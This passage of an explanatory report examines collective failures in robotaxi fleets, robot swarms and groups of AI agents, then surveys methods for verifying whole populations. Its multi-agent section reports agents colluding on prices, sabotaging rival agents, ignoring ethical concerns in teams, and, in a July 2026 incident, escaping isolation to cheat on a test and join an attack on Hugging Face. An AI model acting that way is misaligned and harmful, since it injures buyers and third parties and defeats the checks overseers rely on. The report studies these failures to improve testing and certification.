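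At least four explanations are possible, and they belong to different routes. The cars may have been caught in a traffic jam along with human drivers. They may have lost contact with their assistants, since many people reported that their phones had stopped working. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) quotes Koopman on this possibility and on a third, that there were too few assistants. He put their number at a few dozen, not enough to free 100 cars that get stuck at once.

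The fourth explanation is that the cars blocked one another. A passenger recalled seeing only a row of Waymos, and Gazetteer SF describes videos of long lines of them and of cars stuck in a roundabout. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first Waymo in a line cannot determine how to proceed, the ones behind it stop too. If a human driver behind the first car would have gone around it, this would be a collective failure even with perfect phone service and unlimited staff.

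The public has only videos, witness reports and a short company statement. These are not enough to choose among the explanations, and several may be true at once. The company's logs could distinguish them by showing whether each car had asked for help, whether the request arrived, how long the answer took, and what kind of vehicle was in front of it. Without them, a cautious classification is "congestion with possible overload", with the loss of phone service as a possible common cause.

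The jam also shows the limits of the fixes made after the blackout. A message about dark traffic lights does not help a car stuck in a crowd. The underlying weakness is that many cars can need help or room at the same time, and many different events can cause this.

### Floods and earlier blockages

Bad weather has exposed two more weaknesses. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service in those cities in May 2026 after its cars drove onto flooded roads, and that footage from Atlanta showed one standing in water almost up to its headlights. This looks like a common-cause failure. The cars run the same driving software, so if one misjudges deep water, others are likely to do the same in every city where it rains hard enough. Testing a single car on a flooded road could have revealed the problem.

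On 18 November 2026, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco during a storm and caused traffic jams, so Waymo paused the service there, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Stopping in front of deep water is better than driving into it. Whether the jams were a collective failure depends on whether the cars also got in one another's way or waited for the same assistants, which the first reports do not establish.

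Blockages were a concern well before Waymo became the dominant operator. San Francisco objected to Waymo's plans in January 2023, in SFMTA's *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023). At that point, the large majority of the incidents reported to the city involved Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that General Motors owned. SFMTA wrote in later comments that the situation had since changed.

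The reports from that period are difficult to assign to a route because the city sorted them by their effect on firefighters, such as a car blocking a fire station's exit or driving into an emergency scene. The fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference in 2023 by 7 August, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). To assign an incident to a route, we would need to know why the car stopped and whether other cars in the fleet stopped for a related reason.

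These records contain no reports of amplification, in which a line of driverless taxis turns a small slowdown into a large one. Their absence is weak evidence that amplification does not happen, because the public records cover long stops, while a wave of braking may pass within seconds and leave nothing to report.

### Who counts, and what they leave out

Each source has its own reasons to overcount or undercount incidents. Only operators hold complete data, and they have an interest in how it looks. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo, citing trade secrets, declined on 9 January 2026 to tell the utilities commission how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later Waymo published the figures voluntarily, but insisted that it could still keep other stoppage data confidential. San Francisco still cannot see how long the stops lasted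 or where they occurred.

The definition of a stop leaves out much of what determines the harm. A car that stands in a parking bay for two minutes counts the same as one that blocks an ambulance for forty minutes, and a car that blocks an intersection for 100 seconds does not count at all. The total minutes that cars stood in traffic lanes would better indicate the harm.

City records, by contrast, miss many incidents. The agency says that its staff put their core duties first in an emergency, and that controllers heard of more public transport problems than anyone recorded. It also left out complaints that gave no location. It recorded 42 incidents, while there were 1,593 stops, or about one report for every 38 stops. Some of the unreported stops caused no trouble, and others affected people who had more urgent things to do than report them. The company and city counts also disagree where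 they should overlap. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

A figure can also change meaning as it passes from one document to the next. SFCTA's account of the March hearing puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500. That is impossible if only 829 were in the area, so the figure evidently refers to stops rather than cars.

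News reports and videos over-represent dramatic, visible failures. Many people will film a dozen cars stopped in a tourist district on a holiday, but possibly nobody will film the same number stopped in an industrial area at night. Large companies also draw more attention than small ones, partly because they have more cars that can get stuck. A rise in the number of reports may therefore reflect a larger fleet, greater public interest or worse performance, and the reports alone are not enough to tell which.

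The records also lack a comparison with human drivers, because nobody counted how often they held up an ambulance on the evening of the blackout. Traffic was bad throughout the outage, police had to direct it by hand, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home. SFMTA acknowledges that it can be hard to separate the effects of the driverless cars from those of the outage. But a human driver can usually respond to a siren or a firefighter's shout, whereas the crew behind a stopped Waymo had to phone the company.

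### The missing count of uneventful days

Even a complete record of failures would not show how likely they are, because it leaves out the disruptions that fleets handled without failing. Waymo's fleet in San Francisco had three publicised breakdowns in eleven months: the blackout, the Fourth of July and the November storm. Three failures would be alarming if the city had five major disruptions in that time, but if it had a hundred, the fleet coped with 97 percent of them. A company spokesperson told KQED that Waymo had successfully supported the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup games, but without the number of stops on those days, nobody can tell how close the fleet came to failing.

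The city compared the 42 incidents during the blackout with six on the previous Saturday, which is the closest figure to a baseline. Incidents also happen on a typical weekend day, but the blackout produced about seven times as many. One ordinary day is not enough to show how much the number normally varies.

Uneventful days are also evidence only about fleets of about the same size, so a company that quintuples its fleet cannot simply carry over its earlier record. In the invented example, 300 cars could go through any number of such blackouts without a lasting queue, and that would not be evidence about how 600 would do. Similarly, Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages but failed in a large one.

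A good crash record does not fill the gap either. Waymo says its cars cause 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, a figure that Entrepreneur repeats. That may well be right, and it would be an important benefit. But the figure does not count a car that stops in front of an ambulance without crashing, even if the delay harms the patient.

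## Evidence from groups of AI agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text. An AI agent gives such a model a goal and runs it in a loop, where the model writes a command or message, receives the result and continues until it finishes or gets stuck. Like robotaxis, these agents often run as many copies of one design that share the same services, and developers mostly test them one at a time. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found hardly any tests of interacting agents in the reports that companies publish with new models.

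### A bias that single agents did not show

In one experiment, groups developed a preference that their members did not seem to have. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a naming game played by 24 copies of one model. In each turn, a program pairs two agents at random, and each picks a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent sees only its own last five turns, and its instructions do not mention a larger group. Every group settled on a single letter, within about fifteen rounds for three of the four models tested.

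The letters are interchangeable, but some won far more often than others. The clearest test used only two letters, Q and M. Agents with an empty memory showed no significant preference. One model, Llama 3.1, picked M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials. By an agent's third turn, that had risen to 56 percent, and groups tended to adopt M.

In the Llama 3.1 data, the preference came from a bias in how single agents responded to their history. After two failures in a row, agents that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 percent. A test with an empty memory could not reveal this bias, but an examiner could have found it in one agent by supplying invented histories, much as a two-car test measures how a follower responds to its leader. However, the number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of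 letters. With five remembered turns, two letters give 4^5, or 1,024, histories, and ten letters give 100^5, or ten billion.

A minority could also change the whole group's choice. Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always played the other one. These agents had to make up between 2 and 67 percent of the group to overturn the agreement, depending on the model and the letter.

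### One model alone and in a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks with more at stake than the choice of a letter. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave the same model 12 tasks twice, once as a single agent and once as a team of agents with different roles. In each task, a business goal conflicts with ethics. Ten tasks involve writing consulting proposals, based on cases in which US agencies took action against companies. Another is to build a news recommender from data in which false articles attract more views. The last is to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

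With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, teams served the business goals better than single agents did but scored lower on ethics. Part of the ethics gap in the consulting tasks arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals still left 78 percent of the gap. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the single agents' proposals 0.72.

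The transcripts suggest how this happens without any obvious malfunction. A manager agent splits up the task, and an agent that only projects costs or searches the web never considers the whole proposal. Ethical limits are not passed on when the manager leaves them out of the smaller assignments. Some agents raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and then stopped emailing those agents. Reviewers often approved work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

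The next table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on ethics, again on a scale from 0 to 1, with this model and a newer one.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In two settings, training the individual model better almost closed the gap between single agents and teams. In the third, the newer model improved both equally, so the gap remained, and testing only single agents would not have revealed it. The GPT models tested showed no gap in most scenarios, in one case because the single agent already scored poorly. Shen and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, therefore claim only that such gaps exist in realistic cases.

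### Shared resources

A 2024 simulation called GovSim let groups of agents draw on a shared resource, such as a fishery, that recovers only if they hold back. Few models sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to the agents' inability to reason about long-term consequences. If so, the fault lay with the individual agents, and better models might succeed. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably bring cooperation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of the fishery in which five agents could make their own rules. The agents drafted rules that would have saved the group and then voted them down.

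The failure can also occur when every agent serves its user well. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups of up to 256. To make this affordable, they had each model write a strategy once and turn it into a short program, with instructions to favour either the group or the user. In one of their games, each agent can keep one unit or contribute it to a pool, which doubles and is shared equally:

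payoff = 2·(number of contributors) / (group size) + 1 if the agent keeps its unit

If everyone contributes, each agent receives 2 units, and if nobody does, each receives 1. But a contributor gets back only half of its own unit in a group of 4, and only 3 percent of it in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total payoffs were low.

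Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an overload much like the one in San Francisco. Agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Unlike waiting robotaxis, these agents kept sending new requests.

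The agents' similarity contributed to the overload, since copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice. The system might have handled the load if only one agent had flooded the queue. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a program the same name. Willis and colleagues mention a case outside the laboratory, in which programs gathering training data for language models overwhelmed small code-hosting sites.

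### Pricing agents

Sellers' agents can also harm buyers by cooperating with one another. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the concern that algorithms reach prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market, with identical costs and instructions to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A test of a single agent could not have shown this, because collusion requires more than one agent.

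According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), existing studies typically assume nearly identical agents, but differences in patience undermine collusion. In an invented example, three colluding sellers share a profit of 90 per round, so each gets 30. A seller that undercuts the others gets all 90 once and nothing afterwards. If it values each round at 80 percent of the one before, continued collusion is worth 30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150, which is more than the 90 from undercutting. At 60 percent, collusion is worth only 75, so undercutting is more profitable. One impatient seller can therefore break the agreement, so variety among sellers protects buyers here, much as variety among drivers may steady traffic.

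### Deadlock and escalation

AI agents can deadlock, each waiting for another in a circle, as robots can at a crossroads. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) adapts a classic puzzle in which five diners sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each diner needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five take the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat. The table shows how often groups of five copies of a model deadlocked in 20 or 30 runs.

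| Model | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |

When all the agents acted at once, random choices led to fewer deadlocks than any model, although the difference from GPT-5.2 may be due to chance. A likely reason is that copies of one model often reach for the fork on the same side, while random choices vary. The figures overstate permanent deadlock, because the benchmark records a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and no agent has two, even though an agent could still put its fork down. It also counts runs that are unfinished after 30 steps as deadlocks. This explains Claude's poor result when its agents acted in turn, since they spent about a third of their moves waiting.

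Small changes to the rules prevented most of the deadlocks for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the highest deadlock rate. Three rounds of messages before each move reduced the rate from 90 percent to zero, while one round reduced it only to 87 percent. A one-paragraph instruction telling even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left also reduced it to zero. Asking agents to consider what the others would do reduced it to 5 percent. In groups of ten the rate was 10 percent, partly because a deadlock then requires all ten agents to hold exactly one fork each.

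Anthropic's researchers observed something closer to a livelock. They asked three copies of a model to convert the same program into three different languages without telling them about one another. The agents assumed the others were sabotaging their work and retaliated, for example by disabling accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs. The researchers ran this 120 times with each model. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but 98 percent of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the rest.

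The conflict arose from interaction, since a lone agent would have had no rival to attack. It is less clear that the agents behaved as designed. Each agent's instructions were reasonable on their own, but nobody asked for sabotage. A single-agent test with a simulated rival might have exposed the tendency to sabotage.

### Errors that fade and errors that spread

A mistake in one agent's message can grow or shrink as other agents use it, so the comparison with platoons is unusually direct. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers along chains of different models, with each model refining the previous one's answer. Over three agents, a score for false statements fell from 0.422 to 0.272. They call the ratio of the final score to the first, 0.644, an amplification factor. If both links contributed equally, each reduced the score by about 20 percent.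 This small chain damped errors, but the quality of the answers fell slightly.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports the opposite for six common frameworks for building teams of agents. A single planted error led to widespread failure, and the outcome depended on how the agents were connected. Adding a layer that tracked where claims came from kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs. The two findings are compatible because Jamshidi and colleagues measured ordinary mistakes in short chains, while *From Spark to Fire* tested an error chosen as an attack. The response of a car also depends on the disturbance, since the same car can damp fast oscillations and amplify slow ones.

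Groups of agents can also fail to use correct information that their members have. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to make decisions, such as whom to hire. The facts shared by all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

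### A classification by goals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. It leaves out risks that would arise in essentially the same way with a single system, which is similar to the test of imagining one machine alone.

| Failure | Agents' goals | What people want | Example |
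|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | Diners who all take the left fork |
| Conflict | Different | Cooperation | A fishery that collapses |
| Collusion | Competing | Competition | Sellers that agree on high prices |

To test miscoordination, researchers had two AI agents make way for an emergency vehicle in a simulated driving task. Without special training, the agents failed in 2 of 40 trials. They failed in 31 of 40 after the researchers trained one to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Each agent followed a rule that works when all drivers share it, but the two rules conflicted, as when robots dodge to different sides.

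Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures:

- agents have private information
- small changes spread through a network, or identical agents fail together
- competition or training favours harmful behaviour
- agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops
- agents cannot make credible promises or trust one another
- a group develops abilities or goals that no member has
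- interaction creates new security weaknesses

Amplification fits the second and fourth factors, and overload can result from conflict over a shared service. Collusion has no counterpart among the cars and robots. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination, but note that greater ability may worsen conflict and collusion. The turf-war experiment is more encouraging about conflict, since one of the newest models nearly always reached a truce.

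### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and worked together to cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

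This incident is weak evidence that safe agents become dangerous in groups, because these agents were probably not safe individually. According to METR, the agents that found the others had usually been given impossible tasks by mistake and were already looking for a way to cheat. A lone agent with the same task would probably have tried to cheat too. Most of the agents ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and those running a released model had some of its safeguards switched off.

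The group still made matters worse. METR judged that the agents reached milestones that similar agents probably could not have reached alone. Of 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined in. Some agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue, which Anderson takes as evidence that the group worsened its members' conduct. However, Anderson cautions that agents already trying to cheat may have been easier to persuade. Running the same agents on the same tasks without contact would separate the group's influence from the agents' existing tendency to cheat.

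This is more like the swarms in which faulty robots hold back healthy ones than a platoon of properly working cars that amplifies a slowdown. Unlike in those swarms, though, many of the agents may have been faulty from the start. Tests of single agents on impossible tasks could have caught the cheating but would have understated how far the agents could get by working together.

### How far the comparison with cars and robots holds

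AI agents share several features with vehicles. They form chains in which one agent works from another's output, as a car responds to the speed of the car ahead. They depend on shared services that a burst of requests can overload. Copies of a model are even more alike than cars from one production line, so a bad decision by one is likely to recur in others that face the same situation.

But groups of agents lack much of what made the theory of platoons exact. Nobody has a law for an agent's behavior like the cruise-control law for a car, and one extra paragraph of instructions cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90 percent to zero. A car in a lane has only one car directly ahead, but agents can acquire new partners, as they did in July. Brakes and engines limit how far a disturbance can grow, while an agent with computer access can write new programs. Agents can also reason about one another's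 aims, which made both the agreed prices and the truces possible.

A critic could therefore say that the comparison is misleading. A certifier who relies on it might measure each agent's response, combine the measurements and approve the group, even though those responses may change with the next prompt or partner. Some failures also have no mechanical counterpart. As *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) points out in a study of the year's incidents, an agent can know the facts, verify its partners' identities and still knowingly do something it was not permitted to do. Research on cars offers little guidance about intent, because a car does not brake too hard on purpose.

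This criticism is right about the equations, but the case for testing groups does not depend on them. If an agent's behaviour changes with its partners, testing it alone shows even less than testing a car alone. Measurements of single agents can still be useful. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how agents respond to errors in the messages they receive and used this to predict how errors would spread through six kinds of team. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression, where 1 would mean a perfectly predicted order. The experiments covered question answering with three related models, so they do not establish that the method works for agents that choose their own partners and actions.

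Designers can also restore some of the missing regularity by fixing which agents may exchange messages, limiting how often each may use a service, and setting an order for taking shared resources. The fork rule worked because it imposed an order that computer scientists had long known would prevent circular waiting. Such limits help only if agents cannot bypass them, as the agents in July bypassed their isolation.

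The effect of group size varies across groups of AI agents, so findings from vehicles can't be applied to them without new tests. Longer platoons of cars that amplify disturbances do worse, as do larger beacon swarms and larger groups in the simulations by Willis and colleagues. But in the naming experiments, groups of 200 agreed about as quickly as groups of 24, and groups of ten diners deadlocked less often than groups of five. A certifier would have to test a team of agents at the sizes its operator plans to use, because neither larger nor smaller teams are reliably safer.

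## Methods for verifying a whole population

A certifier who tests a group at its planned size still sees only a tiny part of the group's possible behavior. Suppose a robot moves on a floor of 25 squares, faces one of four directions and is in one of two modes, such as driving on or returning to the group. It has 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 possible states, and each additional robot multiplies the number of joint states by 200.

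| Robots | Joint states | Time to check them at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10^11 | 3.7 days |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 3.2 billion years |

Swapping two identical robots does not change the joint state, so ten of them have about 3.5 × 10^16 distinct joint states. Checking those would still take 1,100 years. The count also excludes speeds, battery levels and sensor errors, and it covers only groups of ten, although an operator may add robots later.

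Certifiers need arguments that also cover cases they have not tested. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* says that testing and simulation alone do not provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots, and recommends mathematical verification.

### Conditions on each member

Sometimes a condition on each machine guarantees how the whole group behaves. String stability is the standard example. An examiner can certify a line of any length by testing two cars to see whether the follower amplifies the leader's speed changes. This assumes that each car responds only to the one ahead, that speed changes are small enough for the response to stay linear, and that cars on the road use the software and gap settings that the examiner tested.

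*Formal Verification of Platoon Control Strategies* (2018) proves the stability of several platoon controllers in HOL Light, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The paper also uses these proofs to derive monitors that raise an alarm if a platoon becomes unstable while driving. Such a monitor could reveal that an assumption no longer holds, for example because a sensor has become slower. The paper demonstrates the monitors only on artificial data.

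### Contracts between machines

Assume-guarantee reasoning extends this idea to other properties and machines. Each machine has a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. Sharf, Besselink and Johansson (2022), in *Contract Composition for Dynamical Control Systems*, start from a definition of a contract as a pair of sets (D, Ω). A machine satisfies the contract if

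for every input d in D and every output y it can produce from d, the pair (d, y) is in Ω

Each car's contract might be that it will deviate from the steady speed by at most 5 km/h if the car ahead does the same. Each car's guarantee is then what the next car assumes, so the limit holds for any number of cars. If one car can guarantee only 5.5 km/h, the limit is no longer guaranteed for the cars behind it, because the next car's contract does not cover a deviation that large.

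Contracts can also expose an overload before it happens. In the invented fleet described earlier, the remote assistants could guarantee prompt answers to at most 10 requests a minute, and each car could guarantee to ask at most once every 40 minutes. With 600 cars, requests could average 15 a minute, which is too many for the assistants even if every car keeps its contract. With 400 cars, the average could not exceed 10 a minute, but all 400 could still ask in the same minute. The contracts would also need to limit how many cars ask at once, which no car can ensure alone.

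When two machines depend on each other, each one's guarantee assumes the other's, and the argument may become circular. Sharf and colleagues avoid this by letting a contract's assumptions about an input depend only on earlier inputs and outputs. If every machine has kept its contract up to one moment, the next step follows, so the argument can proceed step by step from the start.

This kind of reasoning can show that robots never collide, but it may not show that they reach their destinations. Suppose two robots meet head-on and each guarantees to move on once the other has made room. Both can wait forever without breaking their contracts. To rule out this deadlock, one robot must make room unconditionally, which amounts to a priority rule.

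The main practical advantage is that the computation needed to check whether the contracts of the parts imply a contract for the whole grows in proportion to the number of parts, instead of exponentially, with Sharf and colleagues' algorithms. Sharf, Besselink and Johansson (2021), in *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming*, applied an earlier version to the safety of a car following another with sensor noise and varying delays. *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems* describes two projects that verified individual designs and then the combined group, for large swarms of simple robots and small groups of autonomous sea vessels.

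A contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. If a human driver ahead slows by 20 km/h, the car in the example may do anything without breaking its contract. Certifiers would need a second contract for such cases, probably with a weaker guarantee.

### Model checking for any number of agents

Model checking uses software to explore every reachable state of a simplified model. It either confirms a property or produces a sequence of steps that violates it. Parameterised model checking tries to settle the question for every group size at once. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, do this by finding a cutoff, a group size c for which

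the property holds for c agents ⟺ it holds for every group of c or more agents

In the example, each robot moves along its own track with a sensor that may be off by one position. It halts when the sensor reads 3 or more, and its goal is to halt between positions 2 and 4. One property to check is whether a halted robot can be certain that every other robot is also in the goal region. Because this property compares two robots at a time, the cutoff is two, and the software confirmed the property in under 0.1 seconds. Ordinary model checking took more than 14 minutes for 60 robots, which have 3.6 × 10^57 joint states. It did not finish within an hour for 90 robots, and a result for 90 would not have applied to 91.

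The cutoff works because extra robots do not change what the first two can do. The extra robots can copy one of the original two, so everything that two robots can do remains possible in a larger group. Whatever the first two do in a larger group, they could also have done alone. This argument requires identical robots that interact only in limited ways. In the example, each robot has its own track and cannot block the others, so the result does not address deadlock on a shared floor.

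Kouvaros and Lomuscio cite a 1986 proof by Apt and Kozen that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give a correct yes or no for every possible design. This is because a row of simple agents that each remember one symbol can together run a program, with more agents providing more memory. An algorithm that could always determine whether a group of any size ever reaches a given state could also determine whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

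Designers can still obtain proofs by restricting how agents interact. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) gives cutoff procedures for three classes of system. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues) covers groups whose members join and leave during operation, as cars and AI agents do.

*Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports that one series of studies could check detailed probabilistic models only for fewer than four robots. Methods that can handle more robots leave out their physical motion, even though that motion may cause the unexpected behaviour.

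### Faulty and learning agents

A proof that covers groups of any size can also allow for faults in some members. In *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio examined a swarm on a 5 by 5 grid in which a robot turns round when it has fewer than two neighbours in radio range. They then allowed some robots to miss neighbours, head in the wrong direction or get stuck in one mode. They used software to prove that, in a swarm of any size, every healthy robot keeps regaining contact when one robot in four is faulty. The property failed when one in three was faulty. Kouvaros and Lomuscio put the limit at 33 percent, but they report only these two ratios, which don't settle whether the property holds for an intermediate share such as two in seven.

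Choosing the right property to prove matters as much as proving it. A proof that the robots stay in contact would not have predicted the anchoring in the beacon trials, where staying in contact with a stationary robot was the problem. A certifier would also need proof that the swarm gets away from a stationary robot.

Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, extend the method to agents that each use the same trained neural network. In their game, agents either guard a colony or rest. Guarding reduces an agent's health, resting restores it, and every agent loses health if nobody guards. The method represents any number of additional agents with a single stand-in, which records which states and actions occur among them but not how many agents share each one.

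The checks showed that two agents could not both survive for three to five rounds, but in a group of three or more, at least two could. An examiner who tested only a pair would have missed this. However, the network had just two hidden layers of four neurons, and its only input was the agent's health. The checks looked at most six rounds ahead, and some exceeded the one-hour time limit. Language models have billions of adjustable values, so this method is far from able to verify a group of them.

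### Hazard analysis of a whole fleet

A formal proof covers only the machines and interactions included in the model. Hazard analysis helps analysts decide what to include. STAMP, the approach behind Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats accidents as failures of control, not only of parts. Analysts list the losses to prevent and diagram who commands and informs whom. They then ask how each command, or its absence, could lead to a loss.

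Pimentel and Guska (2026), in *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control Of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, applied this approach to robotaxis at intersections without power. They drew one diagram with a single car and a remote operator, and another with N cars that share M remote operators and a wireless network. Only in the second can cars compete for help. Their loss scenarios include remote-operator overload (numbered first), communication outages and immobilised vehicles.

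The analysis counts congestion and blocked emergency vehicles as losses, along with crashes. This prevents a common mistake in testing cars one at a time, that of treating stopping as always safe. The analysis also classifies timid driving as an unsafe control action.

The work is a set of workshop slides by two consultants. It gives no number of cars or requests at which operators become overloaded, and it proposes that cars negotiate with one another at intersections but doesn't specify how. It lists five faulty control actions, none of them by the fleet operator, although in San Francisco about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service.

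The slides also date the blackout to 22 December 2025 instead of 20 December, and name a wireless disruption as a cause, although the published facts fit a queue for assistants better. They show that an overload fits naturally into such an analysis once somebody includes the whole fleet in the diagram. But because Pimentel and Guska presented them three months after the event, they do not show that the method would have predicted the overload.

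### An assurance process for swarms

Hazards and proofs still have to come together in a case that a certifier can examine. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, propose a process for this with six stages:

- define the scope of the safety case
- set safety requirements for the swarm
- specify the data and test environments
- design the behaviour
- verify it
- test it in deployment

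Each stage produces evidence for a structured safety argument, and developers go back to an earlier stage when they find a problem. The process itself does not prove anything, and its result depends on the methods and requirements developers choose.

The example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats at public events. Several of its requirements apply to the swarm as a whole and address the ways it can fail collectively.

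| Route | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Deadlock | Fewer than 10% of robots stand still outside the delivery area at any time |
| Overload | Fewer than five robots ask a trained person for help at the same time |
| Partial failure | The number of stationary robots rises by less than 10% if half the swarm loses half its wheel motors |

The first requirement is a percentage, so the number of robots it allows to stand still rises with the size of the swarm, from none in a swarm of five to nine in a swarm of 100. The limit on requests is fixed at four for a swarm of any size, which makes sense because adding robots does not add staff.

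Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, checked some of these requirements for five robots. No robot could enter a zone in front of the fire exit, and at most one could enter the buffer around it. They ran 1,000 simple simulations, ten detailed ones and five trials with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also built models from the simulation data and checked them with software. All the methods showed that the robots violated the fire-exit requirement.

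The detailed simulations revealed the problem but underestimated its severity. A robot was in the forbidden zone for an average of 46 seconds in the simulations and 73 seconds in the real trials. More than one robot was in the buffer for 11 seconds in the simulations and 44 seconds in the trials. The simulations would therefore have been a poor basis for a limit on how long robots may block the exit.

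A single robot wandering at random would also enter the forbidden zone, so entering it was not in itself a collective failure. A finding more relevant to groups was that robots in the simple simulations spent more time avoiding obstacles, including one another, than searching for and carrying items. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that this could lead to livelock and plan to add random time limits to the avoidance behaviour.

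### Testing at increasing scale

Five real trials are enough to expose a frequent failure, but five successful trials would have shown little. If a group passes n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with this at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a group completes five independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 45 percent. It takes 59 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 5 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent, at the same level of confidence. These limits apply only to the group size, software and conditions in the trials.

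Testing at several sizes can reveal where performance stops improving. *Swarm Performance Indicators* reports how many items simulated warehouse swarms delivered in 500 seconds:

| Robots | 10 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 18 | 33 | 56 | 65 | 74 | 69 |

The paper measures scalability by dividing the percentage change in performance by the percentage change in swarm size. A value above zero means that larger swarms deliver more, and a value above 1 means that output grows faster than the swarm. From 50 to 60 robots the value is 0.8, which is little sign of a limit. From 100 to 150 robots it is −0.14. An operator who extrapolated from the output per robot at 60 would expect about 160 items from 150 robots, more than twice the actual number.

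The warehouse stayed the same size throughout, so crowding probably explains the decline. Certifiers should keep the space and the number of helpers constant as they add machines, unless the operator commits to increasing those too. They also need to test every population size under stress, such as a burst of requests or a few broken motors. A certificate could then state the largest population tested, and an operator who wanted to run more machines would have to test again.

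### Which failures each method can catch

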